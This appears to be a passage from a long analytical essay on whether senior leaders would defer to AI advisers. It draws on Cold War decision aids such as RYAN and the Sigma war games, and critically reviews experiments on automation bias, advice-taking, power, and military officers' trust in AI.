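From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that the Soviets put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. The Board had little doubt that the Soviets were really worried, but found it hard to gauge how deeply. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that had fought for twelve years to get the Board's review released, announced that the review showed the war scare was real.

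In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war and that RYAN could not have given a warning, because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German counterparts that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies were still arguing about which signs of attack to include, and they did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYAN was a "burdensome waste of time".

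Miles also notes that the Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer. By his account, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes. Anyone who feared that the exercise concealed a real strike would have had reason to stay on alert that day. Miles traces most claims of a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

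Miles has the better case on the danger of war, because a Politburo that expected a nuclear attack would hardly have spent its next meeting choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. His evidence about the computer is less conclusive, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed and East German officials knew only what the KGB chose to tell them. The list of 292 signs of an attack also seems different from the model with 40,000 items on national strength. The KGB could have been running some version of the model while the list was unfinished, although Miles does not propose this.

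Even if the American panel was right about the model, Soviet leaders do not seem to have deferred to it. If they had, their fear should have peaked in 1984, when the score stood five points above the danger line. Yet by the middle of that year, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, RYAN had lost its urgency, and in November the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to resume arms talks. When the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the reply was "a strong Russian expletive". The test is imperfect because the score never fell below the danger line, but the result fits the rest of the story, in which Andropov was already suspicious before the search for signs began.

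It is also unclear how strongly Andropov held those suspicions. Two months after warning the KGB conference of war, he told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war", as Miles found in East German records. He may have exaggerated the threat to motivate his officers, or played it down to reassure an ally. Either way, a warning system built around the fears he expressed to the KGB could not have given him much independent advice about them.

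### The Sigma war games

Between 1962 and 1967, senior American officials and officers took part in the Sigma games, which explored what might happen if the United States became more deeply involved in Vietnam. The games were not computer simulations. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a game in April 1964 with three teams of about fifteen people. The game used free adjudication, meaning umpires judged the result of each move instead of applying fixed rules. Each game in the series took nearly 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

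In game after game, according to Schneider and Ganz (2024) in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, the American side tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, failed, and ended up in a long war with growing political trouble at home. After the 1962 game, the team playing the communists said it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans had seemed to aim only at not losing. The Hoover Institution, which holds material from the games, reports that the games also predicted the dates on which the United States began bombing and landed marines at Da Nang.

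These forecasts look somewhat better in hindsight than they were. The people who ran the games worked in the Pentagon and may have had a good idea of when its plans could begin. A correct starting date also doesn't show that a game can predict how a war will end. In 1964 the games' director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, but South Vietnam's forces were far weaker than America's. The agreement between games is also weaker evidence than it seems, because umpires who doubted the value of bombing could make it fail every time. Even so, the main warning was right that bombing would lead to a long and costly war, and officials had it before the large-scale bombing began.

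Some leaders took it seriously. George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both wrote that the war games had reduced their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown that they would not work. That was probably too strong a claim to base on a war game, but Ball used the result sensibly, as an objection that supporters of bombing ought to answer.

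Others, including Air Force head General Curtis LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and McNamara himself, dismissed the games as useless and biased. Critics complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results ever went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. If they did not, Johnson's advisers decided for him whether to defer to the games or reject them.

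A president may not act on a result even after receiving it. Schneider and Ganz compare Sigma with recent games about a war over Taiwan, which were so widely reported that the White House could hardly have missed them. The games indicated that such a war would use up American munitions, but Schneider and Ganz write that the United States had not increased its stocks by September 2024.

### From scores to fluent answers

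Accuracy did not determine which of these systems reached the most senior leaders. RYAN, the most doubtful of them, reportedly produced a monthly report for the Politburo, while the Sigma games, which came closest to the truth, seem to have gone no higher than McNamara. These three cases can't show how often leaders ignore good advice or accept bad advice, because there are so few of them and writers remember them partly because they went badly. But they do show that a leader can reject one kind of analysis as subjective and demand another that is just as subjective. McNamara objected to the emotions in the war games, and about two years later requested a system that relied on district advisers' impressions.

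His two reactions are hard to interpret, because the games differed from the hamlet figures in both form and message. He may have disliked the games' conclusion, or he may have trusted numbers more than discussion. If form matters as much as the American panel suspected in the Politburo's case, language models could appeal to a different set of leaders, though none of these cases tests that. For example, a president who trained as a lawyer might dismiss a score of 45 but be impressed by three well-argued paragraphs.

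Scores have some advantages over prose. The hamlet ratings used the same criteria every month, so analysts could compare them over time and outsiders could check them against other observers' ratings. The KGB had fixed its danger line in advance, so anyone who saw the score could tell it was still above the line. A chatbot's answer about whether a rival is preparing to attack has no such line, and next month's answer may differ because somebody worded the question differently. But a leader can ask a language model for its assumptions and for the case against its answer. A Politburo member who wanted to know why the score had dropped would have had to ask the people who maintained the 40,000 weighted items.

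Fluent language can also hide a lack of evidence, a problem that predates AI. In May 1984, US intelligence agencies told President Ronald Reagan that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later complained that the agencies had very little information about what those leaders were thinking, and had explained away facts that didn't fit. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Miles thinks the agencies' conclusion was correct. If he is right, Reagan received a true answer with more confidence than the evidence justified, and he couldn't have known this from the wording. A language model can likewise write "we believe strongly" regardless of how much evidence it has.

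The older systems also left more for the leader to do. The hamlet figures described the countryside without recommending a strategy, and the Politburo could not tell from a score of 45 whether to build missiles, open talks or wait. Someone had to interpret the number and argue for a response, which gave colleagues a chance to object. A language model can supply the assessment, the recommendation and the supporting argument in one reply, so a leader who defers to it can hand over much more of the decision.

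## When do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

People often follow a machine's wrong advice, even when they can see evidence against it. Published rates range from about 4 to 80 per cent, and much of that range arises because researchers count different things. The participants were students, members of the public, cadets, pilots and doctors, and most of the questions had a checkable right answer.

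### The simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that later researchers cite most often on this point. It tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students also had a computerised aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

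The aid stayed silent during six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's fuller account for NASA, *Automation*, reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events when it was silent, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

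The students over-relied on the aid, since they had no good reason to trust it over the gauges. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was about 94. The joystick task took most of their attention, and following the aid was easier than checking it.

The aid still helped over all 100 events. Students with it averaged 88.7 correct responses, and students without it averaged 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so students with the aid did barely better than the aid alone, although the gauges would have allowed a perfect score.

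Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Because the pilots did not apply a rule they knew, a survey asking generals whether they would verify an AI system's advice may be a poor guide to whether they do.

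Skitka offered Aviation Today several explanations: people take mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task, and tend to treat computers as authorities. The simulator recorded only which buttons the students pressed, so its data could not separate these causes. The cause matters because someone who never looked at the gauges might have acted differently if a colleague had pointed to them, while someone who looked and believed the computer anyway would need a different kind of help.

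### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a military task and a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

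Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much and experts trust it about as much as they should.

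The curve does not fully support that interpretation, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A peak in switching therefore need not be a peak in over-reliance. A separate analysis gives better support. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. But very few people were at the expert end, with only 25 of some 9,000 participants correctly answering both questions that tested their knowledge of AI. Switching peaked close to the average level of background, so the people most inclined to switch were ordinary members of the public.

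Most of them were also bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing should accept advice from almost anyone who seems to know better, so some of the apparent deference to AI was probably sensible. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

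### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025, and describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations. About 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

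The researchers looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Those switches as a share of all such rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
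| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| Those rounds as a share of all such rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because about half of the rounds in the denominator had correct advice. The adjusted rates, 18.2 and 8.3 per cent, leave those rounds out and are about twice as high. They come from a statistical model that also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background. The adjusted rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when the system is wrong.

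Even these rates are probably too low for people who start with the right answer. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who had misidentified the aircraft would have seen wrong advice that agreed with the mistake. The denominator seems to include such rounds, even though the participant had no correct answer to abandon. Excluding them would raise both rates, probably more for the civilians, who made more initial mistakes.

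The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and conclude that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. If half of the rounds had correct advice, then 718 and 229 rejections would mean that both groups rejected it about 90 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe, because the cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice, so correct advice must usually have agreed with their first answer. The counts make sense if they include everyone who received correct advice and did not change their answer. A cadet who recognised a friendly aircraft and kept her answer when the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. If so, the 44 to 45 per cent figures are very weak evidence of aversion, and the finding that cadets and civilians were equally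 averse has no firm basis.

The difference in automation bias is better supported. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate is uncertain, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for their adjusted rate (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) is entirely below the civilians' (15.0 to 21.3 per cent). The cause is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their model, people with more AI background made no fewer errors after adjusting for other differences. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and the model adjusts for this using only five practice rounds, which are a crude measure of skill. West Point also selects its students, and they choose to go there.

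The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar and many people had seen one make a mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Testing comparable civilians in 2025 would have shown how much of the gap was due to the difference in dates.

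The cadets did respond more sensibly to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases, in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds. Neither group reacted very differently to AI and human advisers. The cadets' caution was reasonable, but it could not have improved their accuracy, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

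The experiment tested only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants gave just one answer in rounds without advice, so the experiment could not show whether they became less watchful when the system gave no warning. Skitka's students made such omission errors 41 per cent of the time, and these are the errors most relevant to software that filters which warnings reach a commander. The adviser was a label and a one-line verdict, though Defense One described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Horowitz told the same outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

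### Wrong answers from language models

Some experiments use real chatbots, which are closer to what a leader might consult, though the questions are further from war. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

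In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it gave correct answers and 31.5 per cent right when it gave wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

That last figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. With those included, people consulted the assistant and adopted its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the puzzles it got wrong. The figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, since the wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first and people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure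 of the harm, although it averages over people who consulted the assistant and people who ignored it. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant at least twice and had no time limit got only 20.4 per cent right when it was wrong, compared with an unaided rate of 46.9 per cent.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as "the uncritical acceptance of AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning". However, the experiments did not observe whether people had tried to reason first. Someone who worked on a puzzle for a minute, got stuck and then took the chatbot's answer would look the same in the results as someone who never tried. People with access to the assistant were 77 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were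 wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence puzzle by puzzle, people were no less confident when the assistant had misled them.

Doctors are a better test, because they have expertise of their own and a duty to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested whether training protects them against wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice did significantly worse. The course did not make them immune, but the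 trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

The trial also compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between right and wrong advice was almost 40 points, of which about 25 came from the help and 14 from the harm. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study with the same problem, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the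 suggestion was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) avoids this difficulty by recording what experts thought before they saw the advice. Pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, and the researchers looked at whether each estimate fell above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts crossed that line to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes were wrong more often than right, since the experts abandoned a correct judgement in 38 cases and corrected a mistake in 29. The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent (38 out of 560). The rate is low partly because, like the West Point figures, it includes many assessments in which the AI gave the experts no reason to change their judgement.

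People can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did well on its own. A leader who never lets an AI system change their mind would avoid the errors in most of these experiments, but might miss out on good advice.

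### What makes the errors more likely?

A heavy workload makes both experts and novices less watchful, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that simple practice does not remove the effect. Skitka's students had the competing task of tracking a target with a joystick. Those with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

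Time pressure may not make people trust a machine more, but it leaves them less able to replace its bad advice with something better. Among the pathology experts, it did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. When these participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the 75 per cent for people with no limit. But they were much worse at solving puzzles alone, and they rarely both rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

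People also risk following wrong advice when it is hard to check. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, examines this problem. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Some of those rounds hid one of the features that distinguished the aircraft, so it was reasonable to rely more on the adviser. But when people can't verify an answer, neither they nor observers can tell whether they are relying on the adviser too much.

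Lyell and Coiera, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because people who repeatedly check a reliable system and find nothing wrong eventually stop checking. The first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct, which established the system's credibility before the errors began.

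A more accurate system can be safer even if its users follow a larger share of its errors. Suppose one system is wrong 100 times in 1,000 and its users follow half of those errors, while another is wrong 10 times in 1,000 and its users follow nine. The first leads to 50 mistakes and the second to nine. For routine decisions, the second system is clearly better. For decisions about war, the better choice depends on which cases each system gets wrong, because one of those nine mistakes could do more harm than the 41 avoided.

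Explanations do not reliably protect people from following wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a reason for every answer, right or wrong. Drawing on *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, Kahn and colleagues write that both simplistic and very demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. They add that the most effective designs get users to question a system's output and verify it independently.

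In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, followed it less often. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that people with little interest in effortful thinking were easier for an adviser to persuade. These findings are averages, so nobody could use them to determine whether a particular president would be hard to mislead.

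People reject wrong advice more often when they have a reason to be right and are told when they are wrong. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the others, but they still followed more than half. The researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which one helped. A leader facing a possible war has more at stake than these participants did, but rarely gets such feedback.

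The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result. Because of this variation, no single percentage from these experiments can represent how often a leader would follow wrong advice.

### From identifying aircraft to making strategy

The aircraft experiments show that some people will give up a correct judgement, on a question they could check, because an unfamiliar adviser disagreed with them. The adviser did not have to be eloquent or have a long record of success. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the advice caused the change. The results are directly relevant to people who identify aircraft as part of their work, such as air-defence crews. Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public partly because identifying aircraft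 is a job for fairly junior personnel "rather than elites working in the White House". This reasonable defence of their sample is also a reason not to treat the results as a forecast of how those elites would behave.

Participants in these experiments always committed to an answer before seeing the advice. This lets researchers measure whether they switch, but it may also give them a view to defend. A prime minister who asks a chatbot before forming her own view can't switch, so the same test would record no automation bias even if she believed everything it told her. For both reasons, the experiments would tend to underestimate the danger. They could also overestimate it, because a prime minister who has dealt with a rival government for ten years has firm opinions, unlike a civilian guessing at wing shapes, and the participants who did best in practice were less likely to change their answers.

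Participants had to classify the aircraft as friendly or hostile, but in strategy the correct answer is often that nobody knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one, 310 Americans were given six questions, either with or without the option of consulting an AI system. Those with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. An AI adviser could likewise lead a leader to think she has answered a question she would otherwise have left open, even if it doesn't change any view she already holds.

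Strategic advice is also harder to check. The participants could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features, but leaders have no such guide for predicting whether a government will back down. If people rely more on a machine when its answers are hard to check, they should be especially likely to rely too much on its strategic advice. A leader's extra time and dissenting advisers may offset some of this, but participants in nearly all of these experiments worked alone, so we cannot tell from the results how much.

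## Are senior leaders more or less likely to defer?

Experiments on the effects of power, and others on national security professionals, suggest that senior leaders will adjust their views less than other people when an AI system disagrees with them. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a sitting head of state or government, and almost all the evidence comes from people who already had a view when they received the advice. A president with no opinion on a subject, little time and an exhausted staff has much less basis for questioning an AI system's answer, and several pressures of high office encourage accepting it.

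### How to measure the pull of advice

Most experiments on advice follow the same steps. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a prime minister estimates the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, an AI system estimates it at 60 per cent, and she then revises her estimate to 50 per cent. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between the two original estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

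Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how accurate she and the system are. If both are equally accurate and their errors are independent, she will do best on average by giving the system a weight of 0.5, for a final estimate of 40 per cent. A weight of 0.75 is right if her squared error is typically three times the system's. If she and the system have both relied on the same faulty intelligence report, their errors are no longer independent, and combining the two estimates removes less of the error. People tend to give advice too little weight. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the usual weight at 0.30 to 0.35 and notes that this makes people's estimates less accurate.

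Like the aircraft experiments, the formula doesn't cover leaders who ask a chatbot before forming a view. It also fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Nor does it measure whether leaders ask for advice at all, and a general might give an AI system's forecasts great weight but seldom ask for one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game that separates the decision to ask for advice from the decision about how much weight to give it. The players act as city managers. In one part of the game the advice appears automatically, and in another they must enter a code within a time limit to get it.

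### Do powerful people ignore advice?

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 208 professionals who were about to start a business degree. They rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how far they took advice. Those with more power took less advice, but the link was weak: one standard deviation more power went with about an eighth of a standard deviation less advice-taking. More powerful people were also more confident in their own judgement, which seemed to explain much of the link. The researchers then asked 63 undergraduates to estimate university tuition fees and showed them another student's estimates, which were almost exactly right. Students who felt more powerful in their daily lives adjusted their own estimates less towards the other student's. In a later experiment,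 participants made to feel powerful also ended up with less accurate answers.

In *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, a summary for their business school, See and Morrison apply the result to people "such as CEOs or presidents of countries". The people they surveyed were much more junior: they were 28 years old on average and had about seven people reporting to them.

The most dramatic results come from *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012). Students wrote four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. They then estimated people's weights from photographs or the value of coins in a jar, with another participant's estimate as advice. In the first experiment, students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 66 per cent of their judgements, compared with 34 per cent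 for those who had written about a trip to the supermarket and 26 per cent for those who had written about being in someone else's power.

Having a better adviser did not make powerful participants more willing to take advice. In the third experiment, the researchers told some students that their adviser was among the top 5 per cent of performers and others that theirs was average. Students who felt powerless ignored the average adviser in 31 per cent of judgements and the expert in 7 per cent. Those who felt powerful ignored both more than half the time. They also felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert, and Tost and colleagues argue that they resisted good advice because it threatened their standing. In the last experiment, leading powerful participants to feel cooperative made them give more weight to experts than to novices.

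These effects are suspiciously large. In the coin experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.14 among students who felt powerful and 0.63 among those who felt powerless. A writing task of a few sentences produced that gap, which is about 1.4 standard deviations. Harvard University has since found that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, committed research misconduct in papers other than this one, which she denies. That is another reason to rely more on See and colleagues, who found smaller effects in the same direction.

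These experiments used only human advice, so they did not test whether powerful people resist AI advice as strongly. They may resist it less if rivalry is what makes them resist experts, since a president can see an ambitious foreign minister as a competitor but would hardly see a chatbot as one.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues compared machine advice with human advice and found that ordinary people usually preferred the machine's. In one experiment, 88 per cent chose to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate instead of another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 per cent still chose the algorithm's. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore people's attachment to their own opinions.

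Their last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then saw the same numerical advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from people.

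The public gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either human or algorithmic advice, on average less than the 30 per cent that is usual in such experiments. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the public did better than the professionals with the algorithm's advice because the professionals had largely ignored it.

That loss of accuracy rests on only three forecasts, two of which were close calls. The advice gave Tesla a 20 per cent chance of passing 80,000, and Tesla fell short by 3,770 cars. If it had sold 5 per cent more, ignoring the advice would have looked wise. The advice gave the sanctions a 12 per cent chance, but they came on 29 December, so anyone who had started with a higher figure did better by ignoring the advice. There is stronger evidence that the professionals gave the advice little weight than that doing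 so made their forecasts less accurate.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise. The professionals made forecasts at work only somewhat more often than the public did, averaging 3.7 on a seven-point scale against 2.3. Sixty-seven of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public sample. That imbalance may explain part of the gap, because See and colleagues had found that women took more advice than men, but Tost and colleagues found no such difference.

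*Algorithms and Influence* reports survey experiments about crises between states, in which US national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This suggests that experts do not automatically treat a machine's analysis as superior. Their reluctance is not necessarily algorithm aversion, since it is reasonable to want more certainty before acting on an unfamiliar source when a mistake could start a war.

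The largest military experiment concerns a lower level of command. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces a summary of research in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, the researchers found strong evidence of aversion to the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion. A soldier may believe the system identified the target correctly and still refuse the strike because it would kill too many civilians, so calling that refusal aversion treats a moral judgement as an error about accuracy.

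### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, the ranks from which the US military draws its future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the survey's conjoint experiment, which varied many features of a scenario at once to find out which ones affected trust. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. After each one, they rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

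| Feature | What varied | How trust changed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal tasks | Higher for intelligence collection (0.68) and protection (0.66) than for strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | Rose from 0.59 to 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | Highest for mixed control (0.68), lowest for full autonomy (0.59) |
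| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | Fell to 0.47 at the highest level |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Lowest (0.58) when the technology saved fewest |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | Highest (0.67) for a high contribution |
| Regulation | None, US or international | Higher with US (0.66) or international rules (0.67) |
| Other users | Two adversaries, two allies or two partners | No clear effect |

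Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Moving from the lowest level of deaths to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, while moving from moderate to maximum precision raised it by 0.11. Officers also distrusted full autonomy more when the technology carried out strikes. Their answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko repeated a scenario at the end, they gave it the same rating 87 per cent of the time.

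Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concludes that officers do not defer uncritically to machines and describes them as questioning the merits of working with AI. Their trust ratings were somewhat more favorable than this description suggests. Average trust was around 0.65 for most features, or about 3.6 on the original five-point scale. Among the levels in the table, it fell below the midpoint only when the technology killed the most civilians. Some officers were much more hostile. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," which would be algorithm aversion if he acted on it.

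A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence on strategic advice is that the officers received no recommendation to accept or reject. Lushenko presents the experiment as a study of AI in strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe a technology by its platform, its precision and how many people it would kill and save, which sounds like a weapon. The officers also knew those numbers before they rated the technology, whereas a leader has to decide whether to follow advice before the results are known. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably shape trust at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who doubts this could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

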